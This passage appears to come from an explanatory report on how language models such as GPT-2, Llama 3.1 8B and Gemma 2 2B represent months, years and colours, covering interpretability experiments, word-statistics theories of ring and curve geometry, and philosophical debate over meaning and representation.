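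These failures suggest that the circuit reflects a tendency to predict that the second year in a text will be later than the first. A test with random lists of years fits this reading. After a short list, GPT-2 mostly continued with a larger number than the last one. The same circuit produced this preference, which disappeared only when the list reached about 20 entries. Hanna and colleagues place the mechanism between memorisation and general mathematical ability. It can pick out the relevant number and apply the same operation in several contexts, but it does not reliably detect when the opposite operation is needed.

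### Six months after August

A ring of months suggests a particular way to add months. Put them on a clock face, with January at 1 and December at 12, so that each month takes up 30°. August is then at 240°, and six months is a turn of 180°:

$$240^\circ + 180^\circ = 420^\circ = 360^\circ + 60^\circ$$

The result is 60°, which is February. This is addition modulo 12, but it doesn't require computing 14 and then subtracting 12, because January follows December on the ring. Small networks trained only on modular addition use periodic representations of this sort, so researchers had reason to expect the same of language models.

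*Arithmetic in the Wild* tested the idea on Llama 3.1 8B, a model from 2024, with questions about months, weekdays and hours, and with plain sums such as "6+8=". The researchers found that the model takes a longer route:

1. At the token "August", the activation has a position on a ring of months, as in earlier work.
2. The model copies the "six" to the last token of the prompt at around layer 15, and the month follows by layer 18.
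3. The MLP in layer 18 adds the two as ordinary numbers, 6 + 8 = 14.
4. Later layers turn 14 into February. A ring for the answer becomes visible at the last token only in layers 22 to 25.

The model answered every month question correctly when the sum was 12 or less, but only 55% when the answer ran past December. The gap was similar for hours (100% against 61%) and smaller for weekdays (95% against 65%). These errors suggest that the model does not simply rotate around a ring, because four months after November would then be no harder than four months after January. Both would require the same rotation.

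Longer periods run past December more often, so part of the gap could come from the size of the numbers. The reported accuracies allow a rough check. Of the 144 questions that add one to twelve months, 66 stay within the year, and the model got all of these right. Its overall accuracy of 81.9% implies about 52 correct answers out of the remaining 78, or 67%. The gap is smaller for these shorter periods but remains.

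### Swapping parts of the calculation

To locate each step, the researchers searched for a small set of directions that carries one ingredient of the calculation. Let $h_o$ be the activation for the original prompt, $h_c$ the activation for another prompt, and $R$ a matrix whose columns are the directions. They replaced only the part of the activation that lies along these directions:

$$h = h_o + R\,(R^\top h_c - R^\top h_o)$$

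For example, they took the starting month from "six months after October" and put it into "two months after April". If the directions encode the starting month, the answer should change from June to December. The researchers adjusted $R$ to make such swaps work as often as possible, then tested it on new pairs of prompts. The table gives the percentage of swaps that produced the predicted result, for each of the two inputs just before the MLP in layer 18 and for the answer just after it.

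| Task | Starting value | Amount added | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 93.4 | 97.5 | 85.2 |
| Weekdays | 98.7 | 98.5 | 98.3 |
| Hours | 94.0 | 95.6 | 94.3 |
| Plain addition | 61.7 | 63.8 | 96.6 |

After this MLP, the success rate of swapping the starting month drops by about 80 percentage points, because the model has already combined that month with the number of months. These tests show where the addition happens, but not whether the model represents the answer there as "14" or "February", because swapping either one would give the same result.

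The researchers therefore swapped activations between different tasks. When they moved the part of the activations that held the answer from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". For months, the swap produced the expected answer about as often as the model answers such questions correctly without it. For weekdays and hours, it did so at least 40% of the time. If the model normally worked out months on a ring of twelve, it would be unclear why its later layers can turn the number 14 into a month.

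In the reverse swap, the researchers moved the answer part from "six months after August" into a plain addition prompt, and the model answered "14" (8 + 6). Questions whose answer is March can have a sum of 3 or 15, and after the swap the model gave different numbers for the two. Both sums have the same position on a ring of months, so the activation at layer 18 still contains the full sum.

The swap produced either the expected number or one exactly 100 too high, such as 114 for 14, in more than 60% of cases. It also worked in 63% of cases where the model had got the original question wrong. When asked which month is twenty months after October, for instance, the model often had the correct sum of 30 but failed to turn it into June. This last step therefore causes many of the errors, which explains why they occur mostly when the answer runs past December. The researchers did not work out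 how the model performs this step. It does not seem to use a general rule for remainders, because it does worse on explicit questions such as "What is (8 + 6) mod 12?" than on questions about months.

### Circles for ordinary numbers

The layer-18 addition does use circles, but they are based on the decimal system. Kantamneni and Tegmark argue in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) that language models represent a number by its position on several circles at once and add by combining these positions. Each circle works like the weekday circle, except that its positions repeat every 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 numbers instead of every seven days. This interval is the circle's period. On the circle with period 10, each unit is a turn of 36°, so 6 is at 216° and 8 is at 288°. Adding these angles gives 504°, which is the same position as 144°, the position of 4. This gives the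 last digit of 14, and the circles with longer periods distinguish 14 from 4 and 24. The circles with short periods are useful because neighbouring numbers are far apart on them. The numbers 13 and 14 are only 3.6° apart on the circle with period 100, but 180° apart on the circle with period 2.

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, the researchers trained probes for these circles only on plain sums, then applied them to the other tasks. The same circles appeared for months, weekdays and hours, although none of their periods is 12, 7 or 24. Steering along the probes' directions also moved the model's answers towards the intended month on average across all prompts. But the researchers had to enlarge the circles tenfold, and results varied between prompts. Steering mostly worked for "seven months after January" and largely failed for "three months after January". The steering results alone are therefore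 fairly weak evidence that the model uses these circles.

The evidence from individual neurons is stronger. Only 28 neurons in the layer-18 MLP, about 0.2% of that layer's MLP neurons, write strongly to the directions that carry the answer to plain sums. These 28 include nearly all the neurons that matter for months, weekdays and hours. They fall into groups that respond with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. One neuron with a period of 10 responds in the same way to "seven hours after 06:00", "seven months after June" and "seventeen hours after 16:00".

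The next table shows the model's accuracy, in per cent, when the researchers switched off these neurons and when they switched off all the others in the same MLP. The calendar questions add at most one full cycle.

| Task | Unchanged | 28 neurons off | All others off | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 91.8 | 40.8 | 89.8 | 14.3 |
| Months | 81.3 | 36.8 | 77.8 | 8.3 |
| Hours | 93.1 | 50.7 | 80.6 | 4.2 |
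| Plain addition | 94.6 | 24.1 | 86.4 | 0.5 |

The model therefore relies heavily on a general-purpose adding mechanism to answer calendar questions. Switching off just the two neurons with a period of 2 weakened the model's distinction between odd and even answers, and some of the probability moved from the right month to the months on either side. But accuracy without the 28 neurons is still well above chance, so the model must have other ways of reaching some answers.

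The account is least clear for weekdays, which have no standard numbering. When the researchers moved sums from weekday questions into plain addition, the results were four higher than expected, as if Monday were 5 instead of 1. In the steering experiment, counting Saturday as 0 worked best. The two numberings may be partly compatible, since Saturday is 10 if Monday is 5, and 10 and 0 have the same position on circles with periods of 2, 5 and 10. The researchers acknowledge they do not understand how the model numbers the days.

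These findings change the interpretation of Engels and colleagues' experiments, in which moving the starting day or month round its ring changed the answer. Later layers get the starting month from the ring. But if they then convert that month to a number, such as 8 for August, moving it round the ring will change the answer in the same way as it would if they calculated by rotation. A model can therefore depend on a circular representation without calculating by rotation.

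This account covers only one model and only questions that require counting forwards. Counting backwards, as in "What month is four months before July?", might involve different steps. The wording of the question also matters. When the question was about when a pregnant woman will give birth, accuracy on months was only 18.8%, and switching off the 28 neurons lowered it to 13.2%.

### Years in factual questions

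Comparing years and adding months follow fixed procedures, but many questions about time require recalling a fact that depends on the date, such as who won an award in 2022. *Identifying Temporal Features within Transcoders for Time Sensitive Factual Recall* traced this kind of recall in Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3-4B. The dictionary entries described earlier, for years, public figures and the pandemic, come from Gemma, the study's main model.

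The researchers compared questions that named a year ("In 2022, who won …") with questions about the most recent case ("Who recently won …"). In Gemma, they found 31 dictionary entries that were active for every year from 2020 to 2024. They then reversed these entries' activations in the questions with a year. If the entries help the model use the year, this should move its answer towards the one it gives for "recently".

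The table shows the probability of the "recently" answer minus the probability of the answer for the named year. A negative number means the model gives the answer for the named year a higher probability. As a control, the researchers also intervened on entries they had not identified as temporal.

| Model and year | Before | Temporal entries reversed | Control entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, 2020 | −0.052 | 0.035 | −0.048 |
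| Gemma 2 2B, 2024 | −0.012 | 0.012 | −0.006 |
| Qwen3-4B, 2020 | −0.120 | −0.015 | −0.036 |
| Qwen3-4B, 2024 | −0.166 | −0.049 | −0.028 |

In Gemma, the intervention removed the preference for the named year, while the control barely affected it. F1 measures how closely the words in the model's answers match the expected ones, with a maximum of 1. For 2020, it fell from 0.908 to 0.381, below the 0.514 the model scored when originally asked about "recently". Much of the probability went to answers other than those for the named year or "recently", so the entries seem to do more than supply an optional date.

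The evidence is weaker for the other two models. In Qwen, the control had almost as much effect as the temporal entries, and for 2024 it had more. Reversing Qwen's temporal entries also lowered its score on school mathematics problems from 0.515 to 0.310, so these entries are not specific to dates. In Llama, the preference for the named year became weaker but did not always disappear.

Adding a year worked less well than removing one. The researchers took questions containing "recently" and amplified about 40 entries associated with a particular year. This closed 18% to 59% of the F1 gap between questions with "recently" and questions that named the year in Gemma, but at most about 10% in Qwen. The prompt still contained "recently", and the researchers amplified the entries at nearly every token, which may have given the model conflicting information about the date. They also left the attention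 heads unchanged, which may determine what information about the year reaches the answer.

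## Explaining the shapes by word statistics

Llama 3.1 8B adds months as if they were ordinary numbers, so its ring of months probably did not arise from a need to rotate around a calendar. A simpler explanation may be the word statistics of the training text. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) argue in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* that the ring results from how often month names appear near one another, and that the curve of years has the same origin.

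Karkada and colleagues start from a regularity in English Wikipedia. After adjusting for how common each month is, how often two months appear together depends almost entirely on the interval between them, so January appears with February about as often as July does with August. They call this *translation symmetry*, because moving both months along the calendar by the same amount changes nothing. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) tests this on a smaller Wikipedia sample of 17 million words. The average value for each interval explained 87% of the variance across pairs of months.

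### From a table of counts to a circle

The theory concerns static word vectors of the kind that word2vec, a method from 2013, produces. Let $P_i$ be the probability of word $i$ and $P_{ij}$ the probability of finding words $i$ and $j$ close together. Karkada and colleagues summarise the text in a table with the entries

$$M_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_i P_j}{\tfrac{1}{2}(P_{ij} + P_i P_j)}$$

An entry is 0 if two words appear together as often as expected by chance, and positive if they appear together more often. It is close to $\log(P_{ij}/P_iP_j)$, the *pointwise mutual information* of the two words. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) credits Levy and Goldberg with first connecting word2vec to such a table in 2014, and extends the idea to next-word prediction.

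Training gives each word a vector $w_i$ so that the dot product $w_i \cdot w_j$ is as close as possible to $M_{ij}$. The best vectors can be found from the table's *eigenvectors*. An eigenvector $v$ is a list of numbers, one per word. Multiplying an eigenvector by the table only rescales it, so $Mv = \lambda v$, where the factor $\lambda$ is its *eigenvalue*. When the number of dimensions is limited, the best solution uses the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, one for each dimension. Word $i$ has the coordinate $\sqrt{\lambda}\,v_i$ on that dimension.

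For the months, symmetry determines the eigenvectors. Write $C(d)$ for the entry of two months $d$ places apart and give month $m$ the value $\cos(2\pi km/12)$, a wave that goes round the year $k$ times. Multiplying by the table replaces each month's value with a weighted sum of all the values. The weights depend only on the interval, so every month gets the same treatment and the result is the same wave at a different height. The sine wave behaves in the same way, and both have the eigenvalue

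$$\lambda_k = \sum_{d=0}^{11} C(d)\cos\frac{2\pi kd}{12}$$

A cosine and a sine of equal amplitude are the two coordinates of a point on a circle. For $k=1$, the months go round the circle once, in calendar order.

### The four seasons worked out

Four seasons are few enough to do by hand. Suppose the table has 1 for a season with itself, 0.5 for neighbouring seasons and 0 for opposite ones. In the order winter, spring, summer, autumn:

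$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.5 & 0 & 0.5\\ 0.5 & 1 & 0.5 & 0\\ 0 & 0.5 & 1 & 0.5\\ 0.5 & 0 & 0.5 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

Its eigenvalues are 2, 1, 1 and 0:

| Eigenvalue | Winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0 | −0.71 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.71 | 0 | −0.71 |
| 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

The pattern with eigenvalue 2 is the same for every season, so it disappears when a researcher subtracts the average before computing principal components. The pattern with eigenvalue 0 contributes nothing. The two patterns with equal eigenvalues remain, and they place winter at (0.71, 0), spring at (0, 0.71), summer at (−0.71, 0) and autumn at (0, −0.71). The seasons lie on a circle in the right order, although the table contains only counts of how often words appear together.

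A visible ring requires symmetry, but neighbours must also appear together more often than distant members of the cycle, as months do in Wikipedia. Suppose writers mostly contrasted opposite seasons, so that opposite seasons had 0.5 and neighbours 0. The table would be just as symmetric, but the eigenvalues would be 1.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. The strongest pattern after the constant one would then be the last row of the table above, which puts winter and summer at one point and spring and autumn at another.

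### Why the years bend

Years have two ends, so their waves do not join up. The result is a curve instead of a straight line, as an example with three successive periods shows. The entries are the same as before: 1 for a period with itself, 0.5 for neighbours and 0 for the first and last. The squared distance between two vectors is $M_{ii} + M_{jj} - 2M_{ij}$, so neighbouring periods are 1 apart and the two ends are $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$ apart. On a straight line the ends would be 2 apart, so the path has to bend in the middle.

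In Wikipedia, the co-occurrence of two years falls off roughly exponentially with the time between them, as $e^{-|\Delta x|/\sigma}$. For this case Karkada and colleagues worked out the whole curve. The slowest wave runs from one end of the period to the other and roughly puts the years in order. The next one separates the middle years from both ends, and the two together draw an arc like the one that Engels and colleagues found in GPT-2. Faster waves add ripples. A wave of frequency $k_n$ has the size

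$$a_n = \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma}{1+\sigma^2k_n^2}}$$

so the ripples get smaller as they get faster. The months have faster waves too. The wave that goes round twice a year lifts and lowers the ring, which would account for the third dimension that Modell and colleagues noticed in Mistral's loops. Modell and colleagues had suggested that curves bend because this helps later layers, but on Karkada and colleagues' account they would bend even if nothing read them.

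The same waves explain why linear probes work so well. A straight line can be built up from sine waves, so a probe can recover position in a cycle by adding the waves with the right weights. If the cycle has many evenly spaced points and the probe can use the first $N$ frequencies, then

$$R^2 = \frac{6}{\pi^2}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{1}{n^2}$$

One ring gives 0.61, as before, three frequencies give 0.83, and ten give 0.94. Karkada and colleagues proved a general version of this result and tested it on Wikipedia word vectors for the years 1900 to 2020. The probe's error on its training years fell at about the predicted rate as they added components.

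### Tests on word vectors and language models

Karkada and colleagues computed their word vectors from 2.7 billion words of Wikipedia and compared the vectors for the months and for the years from 1700 to 2020 with the predicted curves. They also treated each date, such as "January 1", as a single word, so dates in the same month had no word in common, unlike in the test on OpenAI's embeddings. The 365 dates formed the predicted loop.

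They used Gemma 2 2B, a language model from 2024, with prompts such as "The month of the year is January". The months again formed a ring and the years a rippled curve. They tested a text-embedding model, EmbeddingGemma, only on US states. The leading components of its representations varied slowly across the map, as a two-dimensional version of the theory predicts. They did not test weekdays or colours.

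Most of these comparisons are by eye. Storan and colleagues measured the fit for the months, though only in word vectors. The predicted and actual positions on the first two rings had an average cosine similarity of 0.96, against 0.35 when the labels were shuffled. Neighbouring months were typically 31° apart on the main ring, close to the 30° expected if they were evenly spaced.

Some results do not fit the theory. In Gemma, years with the same final digits, such as 1735 and 1835, have similar activations because the model processes a year digit by digit. A theory about whole words would not predict this. The curve of years in the Wikipedia vectors has kinks at the two world wars, because so many articles discuss the wars that those years have different word statistics from other years. The logarithmic spacing of years in GPT-2 is a larger departure, since translation symmetry requires a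 decade to span the same distance in any period.

### Taking away the months' own counts

If the ring came only from how often months occur together, deleting that information should destroy it. Karkada and colleagues tested this by editing the co-occurrence table. For each pair of months they set $P_{ij} = P_iP_j$, as if the two occurred together only by chance, and then recomputed the vectors. They describe this as removing every sentence in which two months occur together, but they changed only the table and did not retrain a language model.

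With 25,000 words and 1,000-dimensional vectors, the months still formed a ring in the right order. The components to plot were chosen without "May", because it is also a common verb. The dot products between months also came close to the deleted co-occurrences.

Their explanation is that the time of year influences many words besides the months. "Ski" turns up more in texts about winter and "beach" in texts about summer. Suppose each word $i$ has a favourite time of year $t_i$, and its probability rises and falls around it:

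$$P(i \mid t) = P(i)\,\big(1 + g(t - t_i)\big)$$

Suppose also that, once the time of year is fixed, words occur independently. In the simplest case $g$ is a cosine wave of height $a$. Averaging over the year then gives

$$\frac{P_{ij}}{P_iP_j} = 1 + \frac{a^2}{2}\cos\big(2\pi(t_i - t_j)\big)$$

with time measured in years. If $a$ is 0.5, two words that peak together meet 12.5% more often than chance, and two words that peak half a year apart meet 12.5% less often. The season appears nowhere in the final table, but it has left every pair of seasonal words with a co-occurrence that depends only on the time between their peaks. Translation symmetry is now a consequence of the hidden variable instead of an assumption.

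This also explains why the ring remains after the deletion. The eigenvalues of the seasonal waves grow with the number of seasonal words, while pairs of months fill only 144 entries in the table. With enough other seasonal words, changing those entries barely affects the leading eigenvectors. The vectors for January and February still end up close together because both have to fit similar co-occurrences with words like "snow" and "ski". This requires compression, since vectors with enough dimensions to reproduce every entry would reproduce the deletions too.

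Karkada and colleagues also tried a much smaller table, with the twelve months and ten strongly seasonal words, and the months still came out in order. The order was lost when they replaced the seasonal words with the number words from "one" to "seventeen". However, they had deliberately picked seasonal words whose similarity to the months follows a yearly cycle, so randomly chosen words are a fairer test. Those also helped, but more slowly and less accurately.

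The result weakens the objection that the rings merely record lists such as "January, February, March", because the rings can form without them. It doesn't show whether weekdays would pass the same test, since far fewer words depend on the day of the week than on the season.

### Words that share dimensions

Word2vec is designed to reproduce co-occurrence, so it is no great surprise that its vectors do. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, found a ring of months in a network with a different task. Their autoencoder receives a list of which of 10,000 common words appear in a passage of WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. It has to squeeze the list into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct it. If $f_j$ is 1 when word $j$ is present and 0 otherwise, the reconstruction is

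$$\hat f_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\|w_i\|^2 f_i + \sum_{j\neq i}(w_i\cdot w_j)\,f_j + b_i\Big)$$

The sum is *interference*, the effect of other words on word $i$. It is unavoidable when there are more words than dimensions, which is called *superposition*. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) gives the standard account, and mostly considers features that occur independently. For such features, interference is noise, so a network does best to spread them as far apart as possible and let the ReLU remove the interference that remains. This account doesn't explain why neighbouring months have nearby representations in the network, although the paper also reports that correlated features sometimes merge.

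Prieto and colleagues show that interference can help when words are correlated. A passage that contains "December" is more likely to contain "Christmas", so a positive dot product between the two tends to improve the reconstruction of "Christmas". If all twelve months are present, their effects on "Christmas" nearly cancel. The clearest example of the benefit is "Beatles", which the network can hardly reconstruct when it is the only word present. In 81% of the passages that contain it, however, the surrounding words improve the reconstruction.

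Sharing dimensions in this way also reduces the total squared weight. Giving each of 10,000 words its own direction of length 1 needs a total of about 10,000, while storing only the 1,000 strongest patterns of correlation needs about 1,000. Training often penalises large weights, as it usually does for language models, and this penalty favours the arrangement with the smaller total. In an autoencoder with 1,000 dimensions, the months formed a ring, and the seasonal words lay near the months they go with.

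The ring depends on the network having few dimensions. In a small experiment with twelve artificial features correlated in a cycle, the network arranged them in a ring when it had fewer than six dimensions. With six to ten it put them in opposite pairs, and with twelve it gave each feature its own direction at right angles to the rest. The months in the WikiText autoencoder also lost their ring as the number of dimensions grew, before the Roman numerals lost their order.

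Larger language models need not lose their rings, because their task still includes predicting words like "snow" after "January", which requires information about which words go together. An autoencoder only has to reproduce its input, so with enough room it can copy each word separately and ignore that information.

### Colour in pixels and in words

If the hidden variable is something in the world, other records of the world should reflect it too. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) tested this for colour in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They argue that networks trained on different kinds of data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. In their idealised version, every event has exactly one image and one description, so two images occur together exactly as often as the matching descriptions do. A network that learns similarities equal to pointwise mutual information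 will therefore learn the same similarities from images as from descriptions.

For the image layout, Huh and colleagues sampled 300,000 pixel colours from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and counted which colours occur within four pixels of each other. They treated colours that often occur close together as similar, and used these similarities alone to place the colours in three dimensions by multidimensional scaling. For the two text layouts, they largely followed Abdou and colleagues, using 20 colour words and the distances between the words' vectors in RoBERTa and in a version of it retrained to compare sentences. They rotated, scaled and, where necessary, flipped each layout to match CIELAB. All three layouts resemble CIELAB, and Huh and colleagues conclude that roughly the same perceptual organisation can be recovered from images and from text.

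They show this match in pictures but do not measure how close it is. The visual result may also have a simple cause. Most surfaces change colour gradually, through shading for example, so neighbouring pixels tend to have similar amounts of red, green and blue. Counting which colours appear next to each other would then recover distances in RGB, which already resemble distances in CIELAB to some extent.

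The comparison is also uneven, because the visual layout comes from raw counts while the language layouts come from trained networks. In Abdou and colleagues' experiment, raw counts of the words around colour terms matched CIELAB less well than BERT-large did. "Black" and "white" often appear together in text, although they are as far apart in lightness as two colours can be. The experiment does make it plausible that photographs and writing both contain some information about how colours are related, but it doesn't support the claim that the same kind of counting extracts this information from both.

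Huh and colleagues acknowledge limits to their hypothesis. Text omits much of what an image contains. Across a broader set of images and captions, agreement between language and vision models reached only 0.16 out of a possible 1, and they leave open whether that is strong or weak.

### An echo of text or a recovered structure

These results can be interpreted under either of Gurnee and Tegmark's two hypotheses. Under one, the model has only stored correlations between words, and the ring of months reflects those correlations. Under the other, the word statistics follow the cycle of the year, since people write "ski" near "December" because it is cold in December. A model that compresses these statistics into a ring has then recovered the variable that shapes them, the time of year.

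Barenholtz provides the most direct support for the view that the model's representations echo word statistics. He trained a linear map to predict Llama-2-7B's activations for historical figures from static word vectors, then removed the predicted part from the activations. This removed at most a third of the variance, but the R² of a probe for the year of death fell from 0.78 to about 0.3. Removing the same amount in random directions made almost no difference. Most of the information the probe uses is therefore also present in word associations. Barenholtz does not conclude that language models lack world models, since the information that the activations hold beyond the word vectors could come from richer associations or from something else.

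Karkada and colleagues' hidden variable favours the recovery reading, but less than it might seem to. They show that a hidden season would produce the statistics and that compression would then recover it from them. The same mathematics applies to word2vec, which can't answer a question about the calendar. If recovering the variable is enough for a world model, then a compressed table of counts is one too. Philosophers disagree about whether it is enough, because they disagree about what a representation requires.

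The ring shape alone can't show whether a model has a world model or only reflects word statistics, because both would produce the same ring where text accurately reflects the world. The two explanations can be tested in cases where text and the world differ.

The years of the world wars were as long as any others, but people write about them differently, and the Wikipedia vectors reflect that difference. A smooth curve through 1914 and 1939 in a large language model would suggest that training had corrected for this bias in the text. The crowding of older years in GPT-2 suggests the opposite, because it is easier to explain by how much people write about recent years than by any property of time.

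Words with several meanings are another limit of the explanation by word statistics. The static vector for "May" mixes the month with the verb, so it does not fit the pattern of the other months. The same distortion appears in Gemma 2 2B when the model is given the word alone. In the prompt "The month of the year is May", the distortion fades as the activation passes through the layers, which a fixed table of counts cannot reproduce.

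Storan and colleagues found a more extreme case in the names of stars and constellations. In their general Wikipedia sample, how often two such names appear together is almost unrelated to how close they are in the sky (a correlation of 0.01). In four guides for stargazers, totalling only 131,000 words, the correlation was between 0.22 and 0.45. Mistral Large 2, when prompted about positions in the sky, arranges the same names on a recognisable sphere. The model must therefore have kept the statistics of one kind of writing separate from the rest and used them when the prompt made them relevant. Those who think the shapes only echo word statistics can accept this by allowing the statistics to depend on context. But the more the relevant statistics depend on what a text is about, the less such an echo differs from a model of the subject.

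A cleaner test would control the training text. Researchers could invent a calendar and write texts that state the order of its months, but in which the month names co-occur in a pattern that suggests a different order. After training a language model on these texts, they could check which order its ring of months follows and which order its answers follow. If the ring followed the co-occurrence pattern but the answers were correct, that would show that the ring reflects word statistics and that the model's knowledge of the order is stored elsewhere.

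Prieto and colleagues suggest examining what a network uses the shape for. They trained a small network to predict the direction from one American city to another. No pair of cities appeared more than once, so there were no correlations between cities to reproduce, but the network still developed a map. When they kept only the map's coordinates and replaced everything else with its average, accuracy fell only from 98% to 93%. Without the coordinates, it fell to 22%. They call such features *value-coding* because the network computes with the value itself. *Presence-coding* features only register that a word is present, and their arrangement comes from the words it appears with.

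Presence-coding and value-coding are harder to separate in a language model. The ring of months matches the co-occurrence of month names, which suggests presence-coding. But Engels and colleagues showed with their swaps that models take the starting month from the ring's plane, as one would expect of value-coding. Later layers can evidently come to rely on an arrangement that began as a by-product of word statistics.

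The statistics of a twelve-month cycle can only produce waves that repeat every 12, 6, 4, 3, 2.4 or 2 months. They could therefore produce only one of the decimal circles that Llama 3.1 8B uses to add months, the one with period 2. The others must come from what the model has learned about numbers.

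## What would count as conceptual structure or a world model

A language model can learn from word statistics to represent the months in a ring. Whether that ring amounts to a concept of the calendar depends partly on what a concept is. Philosophers and AI researchers have proposed several standards, and the same finding can meet one but not another.

### Can text alone give meaning?

The best-known sceptical argument comes from Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, where NLU stands for natural language understanding. They call any observable piece of language, such as marks on a page, *form*. *Meaning*, as they define it, links expressions to something outside language, namely what speakers intend to convey:

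$$M \subseteq E \times I$$

Here $E$ is the set of expressions and $I$ the set of communicative intents. Understanding an expression means identifying the intent behind it. A language model's training text contains only expressions, so "Climbing towards NLU" concludes that a system trained only on form "has a priori no way to learn meaning".

Bender and Koller illustrate this with a story. Two English speakers live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. An octopus taps the cable, learns to predict the replies, then cuts the cable and answers in place of one of the speakers. It manages small talk, but when the other islander describes how to build a coconut catapult, it can only repeat praise it has seen before. When she is facing a bear and asks how to make a weapon from sticks, it cannot help. Bender and Koller put the bear question to GPT-2 and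 got a useless reply.

Chatbots now give usable answers to such questions, contrary to the story's prediction. This is weaker evidence against the story than it seems, because the octopus had read only two people's messages, while a language model's training text includes many accounts of bears, sticks and weapons. The chatbots' success also doesn't affect the definition. If meaning is a link to something outside language, no arrangement of activations can supply it alone. The rings and curves are not evidence against Bender and Koller either, because both accept that what the octopus learns reflects the speakers' intents. Their argument also covers only models trained solely on text, which excludes GPT-4 and other models trained on images.

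Supporters of language models, among them Piantadosi and Hill (2022) and Søgaard (2023), reply that meaning may lie partly in the relations among concepts. On this view, to have the concept of Tuesday is largely to treat it as the day after Monday, the day before Wednesday and one of seven. The calendar is the most favourable case for this theory, because only the way people count days distinguishes a Tuesday from a Wednesday. But knowing these relations is not enough to judge whether "It is Tuesday" is true, because one also has to know what day it is. Colour is a harder case, because red seems to be more than its relations to other colours, although people blind from birth know many of those relations.

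### Can relations fix which colour is red?

In the *inverted spectrum*, an old philosophical puzzle, someone has always seen green where others see red, and vice versa. She calls tomatoes "red" because everyone does. If the swap preserves every similarity between colours, neither what she says nor how she sorts colours will reveal it. A version of the puzzle applies to language models without assuming that they have experiences. If a model has only a pattern of similarities between colours, does that pattern determine which point is red?

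That depends on how symmetrical the pattern is. Twelve evenly spaced hues on a circle can be rotated by any number of steps and also flipped, which gives 24 arrangements with the same distances. Any of the twelve points could therefore be red. A perfect ring of seven weekdays has 14 such arrangements. An evenly spaced timeline has two, because its past and future ends can be swapped.

Human colour space is much less regular. In CIELAB, the obvious way to exchange red and green is to reverse the sign of the red–green coordinate $a$, which preserves every distance. The pure red of a standard screen is at about $(L, a, b) = (53, 80, 67)$, so its mirror image is at

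$$(53, -80, 67)$$

The screen cannot show such a colour, because its pure green, darkened to the same lightness, reaches only about $(53, -58, 56)$. The mirrored colours don't fit the space the real ones occupy. Exchanging yellow and blue fails more obviously, because the most vivid yellows are light and the most vivid blues are dark. With enough colours, only the correct labelling fits well. This unevenness allowed Kawakita and colleagues' algorithm to match most of GPT-4's colours to the right human ones without labels.

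However, the asymmetry is only a partial answer. It helps only if the model's pattern is accurate enough to preserve it, and the same algorithm failed on most of GPT-3.5's colours. It also requires a second pattern already linked to real colours, such as the ratings Kawakita and colleagues had from people who could see them. A model trained only on text has nothing comparable to match its pattern against. The asymmetry also doesn't show whether anyone or anything experiences red.

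Text contains other relations that break the symmetry, such as those between red and blood or between Saturday and the weekend. A supporter of the relational view can argue that all these relations together fit the world well in only one way. Bender and Koller could answer that they are still only relations between words until something connects the words to objects such as tomatoes. The two sides may then agree about everything inside the model and disagree only about what to call meaning.

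### Criteria for a representation

Cognitive scientists use a less demanding notion than meaning when they say that a rat's brain represents a maze. The philosopher Nicholas Shea describes a family of theories on which representations are internal states that stand in a usable relation to the world, such as correlation or correspondence, and interact in processes that help the system perform a task. Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turns similar ideas into three criteria for language models:

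- The activations carry information about a property.
- The model uses that information to perform the task.
- An activation could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property.

A common measure of the first is mutual information, which Engels and colleagues also used in their tests on the rings:

$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y)$$

$H(X)$ is the uncertainty about $X$, and $H(X \mid Y)$ is the uncertainty that remains once $Y$ is known. For a randomly chosen weekday, $H(X) = \log_2 7 \approx 2.81$ bits. If an activation contained only the cosine of the day's angle on the weekday circle, with Monday at zero, it would identify Monday but leave two candidates for each of the other six days. The mutual information would then be $2.81 - 6/7 \approx 1.95$ bits. Seven separate points would carry the full 2.81 bits in any order, so mutual information can't show whether the points are arranged in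 calendar order.

*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) observes that if carrying information were enough for representation, nothing special would prevent language models from representing the world. But representation would then be very common. In *Representation in large language models*, Cameron Yetman notes that a map of Toronto also carries information about the ink at the factory that printed it, though the map doesn't represent the ink. Like Harding, he therefore also requires that the system use the information.

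They disagree about misrepresentation. Harding includes it because a good explanation should cover a model's failures as well as its successes. Her example is "John danced waltzes across the room", which BERT wrongly classifies as ungrammatical. BERT may make this error because it represents "waltzes" as a verb, but testing that requires a way to distinguish a wrong representation from a mistake made later. For example, many of Llama 3.1 8B's wrong answers about months came from the later step.

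Yetman replies that a wrong representation need not cause failure. A driver who keeps to the highways can do well with a map that is wrong about all the other streets, and a driver who reads an accurate map upside down will get lost. He therefore leaves the criterion out. Herrmann and Levinstein consider it redundant for their purposes, since their standard for beliefs already includes accuracy. The criterion is still useful for designing experiments. If correcting an activation also corrects the answer, that is better evidence of representation than if changing the activation makes the answer worse, since almost any damage to a model can make its answers worse.

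A second disagreement, over whether a representation can be specific to one task, matters more for dates. Harding ties a representation to a particular task, whereas Yetman requires it to explain behaviour across all the tasks where the property matters, as a map of Toronto helps with any journey in the city. By Harding's standard, a model could have one representation of the current year for choosing a verb tense and another for answering a direct question. Yetman's standard would make each a poor candidate for the model's representation of the current year, because changing one can leave the model's behaviour on the other task unchanged.

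### When the layout itself matters

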